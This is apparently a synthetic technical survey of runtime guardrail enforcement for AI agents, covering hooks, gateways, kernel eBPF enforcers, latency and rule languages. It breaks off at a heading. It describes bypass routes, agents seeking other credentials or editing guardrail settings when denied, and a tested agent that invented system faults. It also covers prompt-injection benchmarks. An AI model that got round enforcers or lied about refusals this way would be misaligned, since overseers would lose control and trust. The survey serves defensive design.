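# Runtime enforcement of guardrails for AI agents: architecture and latency

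## What a runtime guardrail does and what delay it adds

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time until the task ends. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as a payment, a file write or a shell command. A guardrail is a constraint on what the agent may do and the mechanism that applies it. A runtime guardrail acts after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. The enforcer is the component that decides what happens to the call.

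The enforcer must check every tool call before it runs, which delays each call. Much of the design of these systems follows from this. Engineers try to keep the slow work (reading a policy, working out what it requires, and drafting and debating rules) out of the action path, the steps that must finish after the agent proposes a tool call and before the tool runs.

### One turn of the loop

For example, a customer-service agent for an online shop might have one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds, and work under a written policy. The policy here is a simplified version of the one in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) for a simulated retailer. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and may deal only with that customer's orders. It may refund an order only after delivery, only to the original payment method or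 an existing gift card, and only once it has listed the details and the customer has said yes.

A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent asks for an email address, finds the account, looks up the order and reads the details back, and the customer confirms them. The model then produces a request to run the refund tool, with an order number, an amount and a destination card. Before any money moves, the enforcer checks the request against the facts it holds and returns a decision. If the decision is to allow, the tool runs and the payment system sends back a receipt. The turn ends when the receipt is added to the text that the model reads before choosing its next step.

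The enforcer can also block the call, change it (by putting the original card in place of some other destination, say) or escalate it to a person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a compact formal definition of such a component, there called a monitor. It has an initial state, a function that updates the state after each step of the agent, and a decision function of this type:

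mdecide : State → Tool → Arguments → Response × State

The refund check needs the state because an order number, an amount and a card look the same whether they come from the customer or from a stranger. The enforcer therefore has to record who has identified themselves and what they agreed to. The update function can also remove permissions. In the paper's example, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use, and reading untrusted content removes some of them. A shop could likewise withdraw the refund tool once the agent has opened an attachment from outside.

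Blocking a call can prevent violations of safety policies, a large class of rules analyzed in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026). Every violation of such a policy happens at a definite point in the sequence of actions and can't be repaired afterward, as when a refund goes to a stranger's card. A blocked call has no outside effect, so it can never be the step that completes a violation. According to the same analysis, no gate that decides before an irreversible action can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". At the moment of payment nothing has gone wrong, and blocking it would also stop payments that would have been confirmed later.

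Ray's result deliberately leaves out what the agent does after a refusal, which matters in practice. The agent needs to learn of the refusal, as *Kairos* (2026) points out, or it will continue as if the action had taken place and perhaps tell the customer that the money is on its way. Even an agent that knows about the refusal may react badly. In controlled tests in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a GPT-4o banking agent invented system faults to explain itself when its rules left it no permitted way forward.

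### Making the rules and applying them

Somebody has to turn the shop's policy into conditions that the enforcer can evaluate. This job is rule synthesis, and it can happen before the agent meets a customer. It takes in the policy text, the definitions of the two tools, the fields in the order database and perhaps some old conversations. For refunds it might put out this:

```
allow issue_refund(order, amount, destination) only if
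    the customer is authenticated
    and the order belongs to the customer
    and the order's status is "delivered"
    and the destination is the original payment method
        or a gift card on file
    and the customer has confirmed these details
```

Each condition is a predicate that is true or false at the moment of the call. Writing the rule in this form may take an afternoon or a month. A language model can draft it, a lawyer can read it, and an engineer can run it over last year's refunds. This work doesn't keep a customer waiting because it happens before the call.

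Enforcement takes one proposed call and the current state, and returns one decision. For the kettle, this requires a few look-ups and comparisons, without consulting the policy document again. It happens at every call, thousands of times a day in a busy shop.

The rule above does not limit a refund to what the customer paid, because the policy as summarised here omits that limit, which a human clerk would take for granted. The enforcer would therefore allow a refund of $6,000 on a $60 kettle. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a rule language and a monitor for agents, acknowledges in its threat model that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the installed policy. Doing the reasoning in advance saves time at the call, but it leaves no reasoning at the call that could catch such an omission.

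*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a system whose rules each name a triggering event, a set of predicates and a response. The researchers wrote rules by hand and, in a separate experiment, had OpenAI's o1 model write them from a description of the agent, its tools and a few sample rules. Both kinds of rules are written before the run. During the run, the system interrupts the agent's loop before each action, evaluates the predicates that apply, and then stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or has the model re-examine its plan.

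*Tether* (2026) reports that many production agent harnesses (the programs that run the loop around the model) instead have a second language model review each proposed command before it executes. Because this model does its interpretation at runtime, it can respond to a case that nobody foresaw, but its running time adds to the delay.

### Origins in computer security and control

The enforcement half goes back to the reference monitor, which Anderson described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor mediates every attempt by a user or program to reach a protected object such as a file. The system must invoke it on every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

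*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three properties to an enforcer for tool calls named ARM. ARM is the only route between the model's software and the server that holds the tools. It runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot edit its rules. Its checks form four deterministic layers, and engineers can test each one separately. These properties depend on the deployment and are easy to lose. If the refund agent also has a command line and a password for the payments database, it can reach the database without invoking the enforcer on the refund tool. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for cloud infrastructure by giving only the enforcing layer the credentials that can change anything. Verification also has limits. Agenra's core has machine-checked proofs, but users still have to trust the compiler and the runtime beneath it.

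The idea of generating a safety component in advance comes from a different field. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, started from hardware designs too complex to verify in full. They proposed to generate a small extra component, the shield, which watches the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical properties. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Write p = 1 for an approaching emergency vehicle, and h = 1 and f = 1 for a green light on the highway and the farm road. The shield for these two properties is then

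h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The traffic light controller may handle road sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield still needs only a few logic gates. The shield also needs memory if it must enforce a further property, that both roads show red for an interval before green switches from one to the other. Constructing it is then treated as a game in which the environment picks inputs and the system picks outputs. An algorithm searches beforehand for a strategy that keeps the system in safe states whatever inputs arrive, and the shield is that strategy built as a circuit. It has to respond within the same time step because the traffic light cannot pause while the shield computes.

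Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the method to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their shield can sit ahead of the learner and give it a list of safe actions, as hiding the refund tool until the customer has logged in would do. It can instead sit behind the learner and correct an unsafe choice, as the refund enforcer does. A shield can also look ahead. If a car is heading towards a cliff, the shield must force it to brake long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong. It can do this because its makers gave it a coarse model of how the car moves.

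Shields are harder to apply to language-model agents. Ray notes that shields assume a finite model of the world and conditions that a program can check exactly, whereas a tool call may carry any amount or any text, and a condition such as "this email contains personal data" needs a fallible judge. Computing a shield in advance also doesn't guarantee speed at run time. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) observed in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that earlier methods, which rated every combination of state and action ahead of time, took very long to compute, used large amounts of memory, and caused significant delays at run time because they had to search an enormous table. Their alternative rates actions during operation, only for states that the system could reach soon, and has the answer ready by the time the system reaches one of them.

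### Counting the delay

A single 12-millisecond check is too short to notice, but an agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, so the delays add up over a task. Twenty checks of 12 milliseconds take about a quarter of a second, and twenty checks of one second take twenty seconds. If the checks double the length of every conversation, an operator can easily fix this by exempting calls that look harmless. In the shop, that would probably be the order look-up, since it moves no money. But the look-up reveals addresses and purchases, so exempting it would let the agent read those of a stranger.

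Reports of delay use several measures, which can differ widely for the same system. The mean is the total delay divided by the number of checks. The p50, or median, is the delay that half of the checks do not exceed, and p95 and p99 are the equivalents for 95 and 99 per cent of checks. Suppose 99 checks take 2 milliseconds each and one takes 2 seconds. The mean is about 22 milliseconds, which matches none of the checks, while p50, p95 and p99 are all 2 milliseconds and do not reflect the slow check.

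He and Yu report a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds and a p95 of 21.7 over 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud infrastructure. Of the median, evaluating the policy takes 6.8 milliseconds, fetching the true system state that the policy needs takes 2.1, comparing the agent's stated reason with that state takes 2.3, and writing the audit record takes 1.2. The figures come from a preprint in which He and Yu measured their own prototype. The p95 matters more over a task than for a single call because the chance of at least one slow check grows with the number of calls. If slow checks occur independently, an agent that makes twenty calls has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one check exceeding the p95, and an 18 per cent chance of at least one exceeding the p99.

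Wang and colleagues report mean times of 1.42 milliseconds to parse the rules, then 2.83 to evaluate predicates for an agent that writes code and 1.11 for one that controls a robot. They compare these with average run times of 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. Comparing the time for one evaluation with the length of a whole run slightly understates the overhead, though even ten evaluations would add only about 0.1% to the coding agent's run. A larger omission is the delay after a rule fires. If the system asks the user, the agent has to wait for a reply, and if the model has to re-examine its plan, that takes another model response. A wrongly blocked refund adds at least one more turn of the loop, which timing the check alone doesn't capture. A small delay per call therefore doesn't guarantee a small delay per task.

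A guardrail system needs a default for when a check takes too long or crashes. It can fail open and allow the action, or fail closed and block it. He and Yu's system fails closed, denying the action and recording the denial if it cannot parse a request or complete a check. If the actions are refunds, failing closed makes some honest customers wait during an outage. Failing open avoids that wait but allows unverified payments whenever the enforcer is overloaded, and anyone who can overload it on purpose can choose when that happens. Faster and more consistent checks make the system rely on its default less often.

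### Two test suites

A guardrail must also make correct decisions, and two public test suites recur in the evidence on this. τ²-bench, the source of the refund policy, has an agent talk with a simulated customer in retail, airline and telecom settings and scores whether the agent completes the task while following a written policy. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 tasks in office work, team messaging, travel and banking with attackers' goals to create 629 cases of prompt injection. In these cases, content that the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to steer it.

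AgentDojo's main measures are benign utility (the share of legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack) and attack success rate (the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved). It also reports how many tasks the agent still completes correctly under attack. Researchers testing a guardrail put it in front of the tools and record both attack success and task success, as *StepGuard* (2026) does with a guard model (a model that judges each proposed action). They need both because a guardrail that blocked everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero but also prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. Neither suite measures delay, so those figures come from each system's builders, who run their own timings on their own hardware and choose what to count.

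## Where the check is placed

An operator can run the enforcer inside the agent's process, in a separate service between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system's kernel (the core program that controls access to files, processes and networks). Where the enforcer runs determines what information it can use, which actions bypass it, and how long the agent waits for each decision.

Suppose the shop's refund agent also writes weekly sales reports, using a tool that runs shell commands. When it makes a refund, the agent's program calls the refund tool, the kernel sends the request over the network, and the payment service receives it. An enforcer at any of these points could stop the refund. When the agent runs a script, however, the agent's program only starts it, and the script then calls the kernel directly. An enforcer in the agent's program or on the network may therefore be unable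 to control what the script does to local files.

### A hook in the agent's process

Agent frameworks such as LangChain are libraries that run the loop around the model. They let an operator register a hook, which is a function that runs before each tool call. The framework passes the tool's name and arguments from the model's request to the hook and waits for the result before calling the tool. AGENTSPEC works this way, and its checks took a few milliseconds.

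A hook has access to more information than an enforcer placed anywhere else. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) specifies enforcers and compares their possible placements. According to Errico, code inside the agent's process can read the user's original request, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and any reasoning the framework exposes. For a refund, the hook could look up the message in which the customer agreed to the details.

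The hook covers only the tools that the framework calls through it, so a tool that a developer adds later and forgets to connect runs unchecked. The hook also cannot check what a tool does once it is running. If the agent runs a script for the sales report, the hook receives the command that starts the script but no information about the files the script opens. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's security guidance calls application-level controls insufficient for this reason.

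Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, puts the hook in the framework but makes the decision in a remote service. The hook holds the tool call and sends its details to the service, which looks up the agent's "passport", a signed record of what the agent may do and within what limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. The service refuses the call if the passport is inactive or does not list that kind of action, or if no policy exists for that action. Otherwise, it tests the call against the policy's rules, typically three to eight simple comparisons, then signs its decision and returns it.

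Over 1,000 requests, the service took a median of 53 milliseconds, with a p95 of 63 and a p99 of 76. Fetching the passport accounts for about 20 milliseconds of the median, evaluating the policy for 15, signing the decision for 10, and handling the web request for 8. These times were measured on the server, in Cloudflare's network, so they exclude the round trip between the agent and the server. An agent with a 40-millisecond round trip would wait about 93 milliseconds. Writing the audit log takes another 9 milliseconds, but the service does this after responding.

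Uchibeke also timed a version that evaluates the policy on the agent's own machine, without a network call. It was slower, with a median latency of 174 milliseconds and a p99 of 358, which Uchibeke attributes to the overhead of a Python subprocess. Moving a check closer to the agent therefore doesn't necessarily make it faster. These figures come from a preprint by Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the service.

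The same preprint reports a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a loose policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 under a strict policy. But the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so it would have blocked every legitimate transfer too. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model did not change the enforcer's decisions, but little evidence of how well the enforcer separates legitimate transfers from unauthorised ones.

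If the agent's whole process crashes, the agent stops and no tool runs. It is harder to handle a hook that fails, or can't reach its remote service, while the agent keeps running. In that case, the Open Agent Passport denies the call by default. An operator can make it fail open during development or migration, and the log records that setting. Errico's specification is inconsistent on this point, because its description of in-process hooks lets the operator choose between failing open and failing closed, but its conformance rules forbid any fail-open mode that skips the policy.

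### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a separate service through which all of an agent's tool calls pass. The operator gives the agent the gateway's address in place of the tools' addresses and can leave the rest of the agent's code alone. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway is a commercial example. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how it applies rules, and a worked example from AWS happens to concern a refund, which goes through these steps:

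1. The agent requests a list of tools. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policies deny to this caller, according to AWS, so an agent working for a user without refund rights does not find the refund tool on the list.
2. The agent sends a call to the refund tool with order number 12345 and an amount of 450. With the call goes a signed token that identifies the user and lists the user's role and permissions.
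3. The gateway turns the call into an authorization request. This names the user (from the token), the action (the refund tool), the resource (this gateway) and the context (the order number and amount).
4. A policy engine compares the request with the operator's policies, written in a language for access rules called Cedar. Under the scheme in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine denies anything that no policy permits, and a matching prohibition overrides any permission.
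5. If the engine permits the call, the gateway lets it through to the tool. If not, the agent receives an error. The gateway logs the decision in both cases.

The shop's refund rule needs the order's delivery status and the customer's agreement, but the authorization request contains neither. AgentCore can partly fill this gap with session-aware rules, which are written in a second language called Dogwood. These rules can depend on earlier events in the session, such as whether somebody granted an approval. A gateway still has no access to the conversation. Errico recommends that the application send the user's original request to the gateway when the session starts. If the model instead supplies its own summary of what the user wanted, an attacker who has misled the model has also misled the enforcer.

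Direct web requests, database connections, local file access and shell commands don't pass through a gateway unless the operator turns each one into a tool behind it. AWS promises only to intercept every action "through" the gateway. To make the gateway the only route, the operator has to block other network paths from the agent's machine and keep the tools' passwords on the gateway's side, much as He and Yu did with credentials for cloud infrastructure.

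A gateway's delay comes from the extra network trip and the policy evaluation. AWS's policy page gives no figure for it. In a design document, Errico rates the delay as medium for a gateway, low for a hook and very low for a kernel check, but these ratings aren't based on measurements. The Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds is a rough guide to a gateway's delay. Its hook sits in the agent's framework, but its server does much the same work as a gateway's policy engine.

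A gateway fails closed almost automatically, because a call that cannot reach the gateway cannot reach the tool behind it. The drawback is that one outage stops every agent that depends on the gateway. A configuration mistake can do the same. AWS warns that if the gateway's own account lacks permission to evaluate policies, the gateway denies all tool calls, even those that a policy permits.

An agent should be able to tell a policy refusal from a system failure, since retrying makes sense only after a failure. *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, a developer's blog post from Classmethod, shows AgentCore returning an authorization error that mentions policy enforcement for a refusal, and a generic server error when permissions were missing.

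### Checks in the kernel

A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. This holds for the agent's program, for a script that the agent runs, and for anything the script starts, so an enforcer in the kernel covers indirect actions that never appear as tool calls.

On Linux, engineers can build such an enforcer with eBPF, which loads small programs into a running kernel without changing the kernel's code. They attach each program to a hook, a fixed point in the kernel's work, and it runs whenever a process reaches that point. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, explains that whether a program can block an operation depends on the type of hook. A program at a security hook runs before the operation completes and can make the kernel refuse it, while a program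 at a tracepoint runs after the event, too late to prevent it. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or touch memory it shouldn't. The programs keep their records in shared tables, so a check at one hook can depend on what happened earlier at another.

Galletta's system, BPFENCE, compiles security rules into eBPF programs that run in the kernel, and it rejects any rule that would block an event where the kernel can only observe it. One of its rules kills a process that reads a private login key, connects to the port used for remote logins, and then tries to run a program. Each step is ordinary by itself, so the eBPF programs record the earlier steps to enforce the rule. BPFENCE is a general security tool for servers, and Galletta did not test it on AI agents.

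*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a kernel enforcer built specifically for agents, mainly those that write software. A typical rule is that the agent must run the tests before committing code (recording a finished change). ActPlane records when the agent last changed a source file and whether the test program has finished successfully since then. If the test program has not, ActPlane kills the process that tries to commit. The rule applies whether the agent issues the commit command itself or a script does.

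*ContractWarden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), has the narrower purpose of limiting the damage an agent can do to files that a person has listed in advance and marked "allow", "deny" or "no egress". A process may read a no-egress file, but the kernel then blocks it from sending data over the network. The restriction spreads to any process that the process starts and to files it writes, and from those files to other processes that read them.

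The builders of all three systems measured the slowdown, and Cui and colleagues also measured ActPlane.

| System | Measured by | Workload and machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Zheng and colleagues | Replay of 68 recorded agent actions, 24-core Intel machine | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Zheng and colleagues | Building the Linux kernel from source, same machine | 6.5% |
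| BPFENCE | Galletta | nginx web server sending a 1 KB file, 4-core laptop | 5.5% fewer requests per second |
| ContractWarden | Cui and colleagues | Repeated file reading, virtual machine | 12.0–12.9% |
| ContractWarden | Cui and colleagues | Repeated file reading, physical machine | 35.8–61.5% |
| ActPlane | Cui and colleagues | Repeated file reading, virtual machine | 33.4–61.0% |
| ActPlane | Cui and colleagues | Repeated file reading, physical machine | 136.9–179.0% |

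ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9 per cent and a file-reading test by 179 per cent, mostly because the workloads differ. The session includes time spent waiting for the model, when ActPlane's kernel programs have little to do. The file-reading test consists almost entirely of operations that ActPlane checks. A faster machine increases the percentage further, because a similar amount of checking takes up a larger share of a shorter run.

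Time per operation is easier to interpret. BPFENCE's programs took 149 nanoseconds per invocation in the web-server test. In a separate breakdown by Cui and colleagues, ContractWarden added about 0.26 microseconds to each round of opening, reading and closing a file, raising the time for a million rounds from 765 to 1,020 milliseconds. ActPlane with 32 rules added about 6.3 microseconds each time a process opened a file. A script that opens a thousand files would therefore lose about a quarter of a millisecond to ContractWarden or about six milliseconds to ActPlane, much less than one trip to the Open Agent Passport's server. More rules add more delay, and with 100 of them ActPlane slowed the workloads in Zheng and colleagues' own tests by up to 8.4 per cent.

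No rules fired during Zheng and colleagues' timings or Galletta's web-server test, so the results exclude the time that a refusal and the agent's next attempt would add. Cui and colleagues did not count start-up time or the time a person needs to mark the files. They compared their system with a single version of ActPlane, which has more features, on workloads they chose. Galletta's paper is to appear at CCS 2026, a major computer-security conference. The work on ActPlane and ContractWarden is in preprints by the systems' builders.

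A kernel enforcer doesn't depend on a remote server that can go down, and if the kernel crashes, the agent stops too. The greater risk is at start-up, when the agent might run before its rules are in force. ContractWarden holds the agent's process until it has installed the rules and read them back, and if any step fails, the process never starts. Limited memory is another risk. BPFENCE keeps pending deadlines (for rules such as "close this file within 30 seconds") in a fixed-size table and discards the least recently used entry when the table is full. An overloaded monitor can therefore lose track of a deadline while appearing to work normally.

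### The semantic gap

In the kernel, a refund is a connection to the payment company's address and some encrypted data, so a $60 refund to the original card looks almost the same as a $6,000 refund to a stranger's card. An enforcer there can observe a file opening or a new connection, but no kernel event corresponds to "send this customer's data". This difference between what a rule means and what an enforcer can observe is called the semantic gap.

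To measure how often this matters for coding agents, Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. About 17 per cent of the rules concerned only reasoning or communication, such as explaining a change before making it, and 38 per cent depended on the contents of files. The remaining 45 per cent, which ActPlane's kernel hooks could enforce, concerned a single event or the order and flow of several events. Only 26 per cent of the rules about observable behaviour named the exact commands and files. For the others, somebody first has to work out details such as which command "the full test suite" refers to. The enforceable share is probably smaller for a refund agent, since most of its work happens on other companies' servers.

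The gap also affects what the agent learns from a refusal. An ordinary kernel refusal is just an error code meaning "operation not permitted". In tests with 114 recorded violations, Zheng and colleagues let an agent continue for up to five steps after ActPlane intervened. When the agent received only a generic denial, it then complied with the rule in 31.4 per cent of the cases that ActPlane had detected. When ActPlane added the reason and a suggestion, such as running the tests first, the agent complied in 97.7 per cent. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

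Errico argues that kernel checks alone can never be enough. Some actions are always wrong, such as connecting to a known malicious server, and a kernel rule can block these. For other actions the right decision depends on context, and Errico distinguishes three cases:

- An agent may read customer records and may send email, but sending an email to an outside address straight after reading the records could be a leak.
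- Deleting database records looks dangerous, but is right if the user has asked the agent to clean up some test data.
- Changing a password outside the usual maintenance hours could be legitimate or not, and the enforcer should suspend the action until somebody supplies more information.

Errico concludes that an enforcer in the kernel cannot decide any of these, because it has no access to the user's request or the meaning of the agent's earlier actions. Under the specification, a kernel enforcer is therefore compliant only if another enforcer with access to that context works beside it.

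The argument is convincing for the deletion, since a system call doesn't include what the user asked for, but less so for the leak. BPFENCE, ActPlane and ContractWarden all keep a history of earlier events, and ContractWarden's no-egress mark is designed to stop a process from sending data out after it reads a sensitive file. But this works only for local files that somebody has listed. Customer records in a remote database arrive over a network connection, and the kernel can't distinguish addresses from product names.

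A process's history is also a crude substitute for intent. ContractWarden does not support lists of approved recipients, so a process that has read a no-egress file loses network access even for messages the file's owner would welcome, and it cannot remove the restriction later. Cui and colleagues accept these false alarms because an agent could escape the rule if it were able to declare its own data harmless.

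### Combining placements

A layered design uses a hook or gateway to interpret actions and a kernel enforcer to catch actions that bypass it. In the shop, a gateway would check a refund's amount and destination. The kernel would stop the reporting script from opening the customer database's files or connecting to any machine outside a short list. The kernel rules can be simple because they don't have to express the refund policy.

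The strongest evidence for adding a kernel layer comes from Zheng and colleagues, who compared ActPlane with three methods that check tool calls: a language model, a text-pattern filter and a system that tracks the flow of data between tools. They tested 190 recorded sequences of agent actions. Some broke a rule directly, some broke one indirectly through a script or another file, and 76 complied with the rules. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8 per cent of the sequences, and the other methods did so in 45 to 49 per cent. The tool-call methods caught almost none of the indirect violations, in which the agent's action looked harmless. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences.

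Another experiment tested ActPlane's kernel layer on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes to data inside a separate service. A refund changes data inside a separate service, so the shop also needs a gateway. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

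The kernel layer adds little delay, since a kernel check usually takes microseconds and a gateway check takes milliseconds. Joining the two sets of records takes more work, because to use context from the agent, the operator has to match a kernel event, such as process 4121 opening a connection, with the tool call and customer session that led to it. Multiple layers do not help when they all lack the same rule, such as a limit on the size of a refund.

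A company that uses an agent hosted by a vendor, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, does not control the agent's process, network or machine. Errico proposes that vendors offer a hook that queries the customer's own policy service and waits for an answer before any tool runs. The customer would have to trust the vendor to call the hook every time. Without such a hook, the customer can still place checks in front of its own tools, so the shop could protect its refund service but not the files the agent handles on the vendor's computers.

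### Enforcers within the agent's reach

Anderson's reference monitor had to be safe from tampering, and an enforcer that shares a machine with the agent often isn't. Tools act with the permissions of the account the agent runs under. If that account can change the enforcer's code, rules or settings, or stop its process, so can a tool that writes files or runs commands. The enforcer would have to recognise and refuse every tool call that might disable it, and it can't do this reliably when it doesn't monitor what a script does after the script starts.

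A guardrail can fail even without an attacker. Errico describes a kind of drift in which an agent that is denied permission looks for other credentials instead of reporting the problem. An agent trying to finish a task could similarly change a guardrail's settings file to get past the guardrail.

In-process hooks are the most exposed to tampering. Errico's specification says not to trust the agent's framework, yet it accepts a hook inside that framework as sufficient on its own. The Open Agent Passport keeps its rules and signing keys on a remote server, where the agent cannot edit them, but the code that calls the server is still in the agent's framework. Uchibeke acknowledges that whoever controls the framework can skip the check, and suggests that special hardware could one day prove that the check took place.

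ActPlane separates rules by when they enter the kernel. A privileged program loads the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change them. The agent may add rules during the task, but a checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an existing rule. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for the operator's rules. They treat the agent's additions as an aid to an honest but forgetful agent, because a compromised one could leave them out. In ContractWarden, a model may suggest how to mark the files, but a person must confirm each mark, and a privileged program installs the result.

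Both systems' protection depends on the agent's account having no administrator rights over the kernel. A gateway on another machine needs a similar precaution, because an agent whose cloud credentials let it edit the gateway's policies can change its own limits.

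## Checks made by fixed rules

An enforcer can decide on a tool call without a model by using an ordinary program to compare the call with written rules. The same call in the same circumstances then always gets the same answer, and an engineer can look up the rule behind it. This works only for conditions that a program can test, such as whether an order's status is "delivered", and not for judgments such as whether the customer has a good reason.

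### Triggers, predicates and responses

An AGENTSPEC rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger can be a call to a particular tool or the end of the task, and the rule fires only if every predicate in the check is true. For the shop, a rule against refunding an undelivered order could look like this:

```
rule @refund_before_delivery
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !order_is_delivered
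enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the model proposes a refund, the system runs `order_is_delivered`, a short Python function that somebody has to write. The function can use the user's request and the record of the agent's steps so far.

This rule covers only one of the five conditions in the shop's refund policy. The policy allows a refund if all five hold (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ ∧ c₄ ∧ c₅), but an AGENTSPEC rule describes what is wrong with a call, so the shop has to block a refund if any of them fails (¬c₁ ∨ ¬c₂ ∨ ¬c₃ ∨ ¬c₄ ∨ ¬c₅). Because a check joins its predicates with "and", this takes five rules, one for each condition. A single rule with all five negated conditions would block a refund only when all five conditions failed.

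The operator also needs to choose the response carefully. Wang and colleagues define `stop` as ending the agent's whole run, which is harsh on a customer who mistyped an order number. `llm_self_examine` shows the model which rule the call would break and lets it plan a different step. `user_inspection` prompts the user to approve the action, which suits their example of a person whose agent is about to send money to someone outside the family. In the shop, though, the user is the customer who wants the refund, so the operator would need the fourth response, `invoke_action`, to pass the case to a member of staff.

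Simple rules can cover many cases. In tests with a simulated household robot, one rule prevented 96 of 250 risky scenarios by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. With a dozen hand-written rules, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The researchers knew the kinds of hazard in the benchmark when they wrote the rules, so the result shows that such rules can work but is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

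If no rule fires, AGENTSPEC lets the action go ahead, so an agent can freely use a new tool that no rule mentions.

### Permissions and prohibitions

Cedar, the language behind the AgentCore gateway, instead denies whatever no rule permits. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language in which each rule either permits or forbids. A rule names who may do what to which resource, and can add conditions. The following pair adapts an example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

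```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

A $60 refund on last week's order matches only the first rule, so the engine allows it. A $60 refund on a four-month-old order matches both, and the engine denies it because the prohibition overrides the permission. A $600 refund on last week's order matches neither, and the engine denies it because nothing permits it.

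Two rules that each look reasonable can conflict. In another example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold-tier customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund to a gold customer. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a program to translate rules into logical formulas and search for such conflicts. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, one such search took 75.1 milliseconds on average. An operator runs the analysis before installing the rules, so it doesn't delay the agent's actions.

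Cedar rules are quick to evaluate because they can't change data or contain general loops. Most operations take constant time, and those that go through a list take time proportional to its length, so no request can keep the engine running indefinitely. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, so the engine can skip any rule that can't apply to the request, such as a rule about discounts when the request is for a refund. Skipping those rules made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average in tests with rules written from templates.

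Cutler and colleagues also compared Cedar with two other open-source languages, using randomly generated requests to three example applications, one of which manages to-do lists. Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. Most of the team worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, and none of the applications was an agent. These ratios support the case for a restricted language, but they don't measure how long a check would delay a refund. In a gateway, the network trip will probably take longer than the evaluation.

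### Rules about sequences

Cedar evaluates each request separately. If the agent asks for ten refunds of $499, the first rule above permits all ten. To limit them, or to require a look-up before a refund, the enforcer has to keep a record of what has already happened.

The standard model for this is the security automaton, which the computer scientist Fred Schneider introduced in 2000. It has a set of states and a table of transitions between them. It reads each action before the program carries it out, moves to the next state if the table has a transition for that action, and stops the program if it doesn't. A small automaton for refunds has three states:

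```
A  nobody identified       customer identified   → B
B  customer identified     customer says yes     → C
C  refund confirmed        refund issued         → B
```

The conversation starts in state A. Only C has a transition for a refund, so the automaton blocks any refund the agent proposes in A or B. After a refund, the automaton returns to B, and the customer must agree again before the next one. All other events leave the state unchanged. ActPlane's rule that an agent must run the tests before committing code has a similar form.

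Each check takes one table look-up, however long the conversation, because the current state contains everything in the history that the rule depends on. A practical version also has to store values such as the order number and the amount. If C did not include them, the customer's agreement to a $60 refund would also allow one of $6,000.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended the idea with edit automata, which can drop an action or insert one and let the program continue. If the agent proposes a refund to a stranger's card, an edit automaton could drop that call and insert a refund to the original card. It could also hold a call until later events show that it is acceptable, which lets it enforce some additional policies. Holding calls is awkward with an agent because the agent usually has to wait for each result before it can continue.

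### Dogwood

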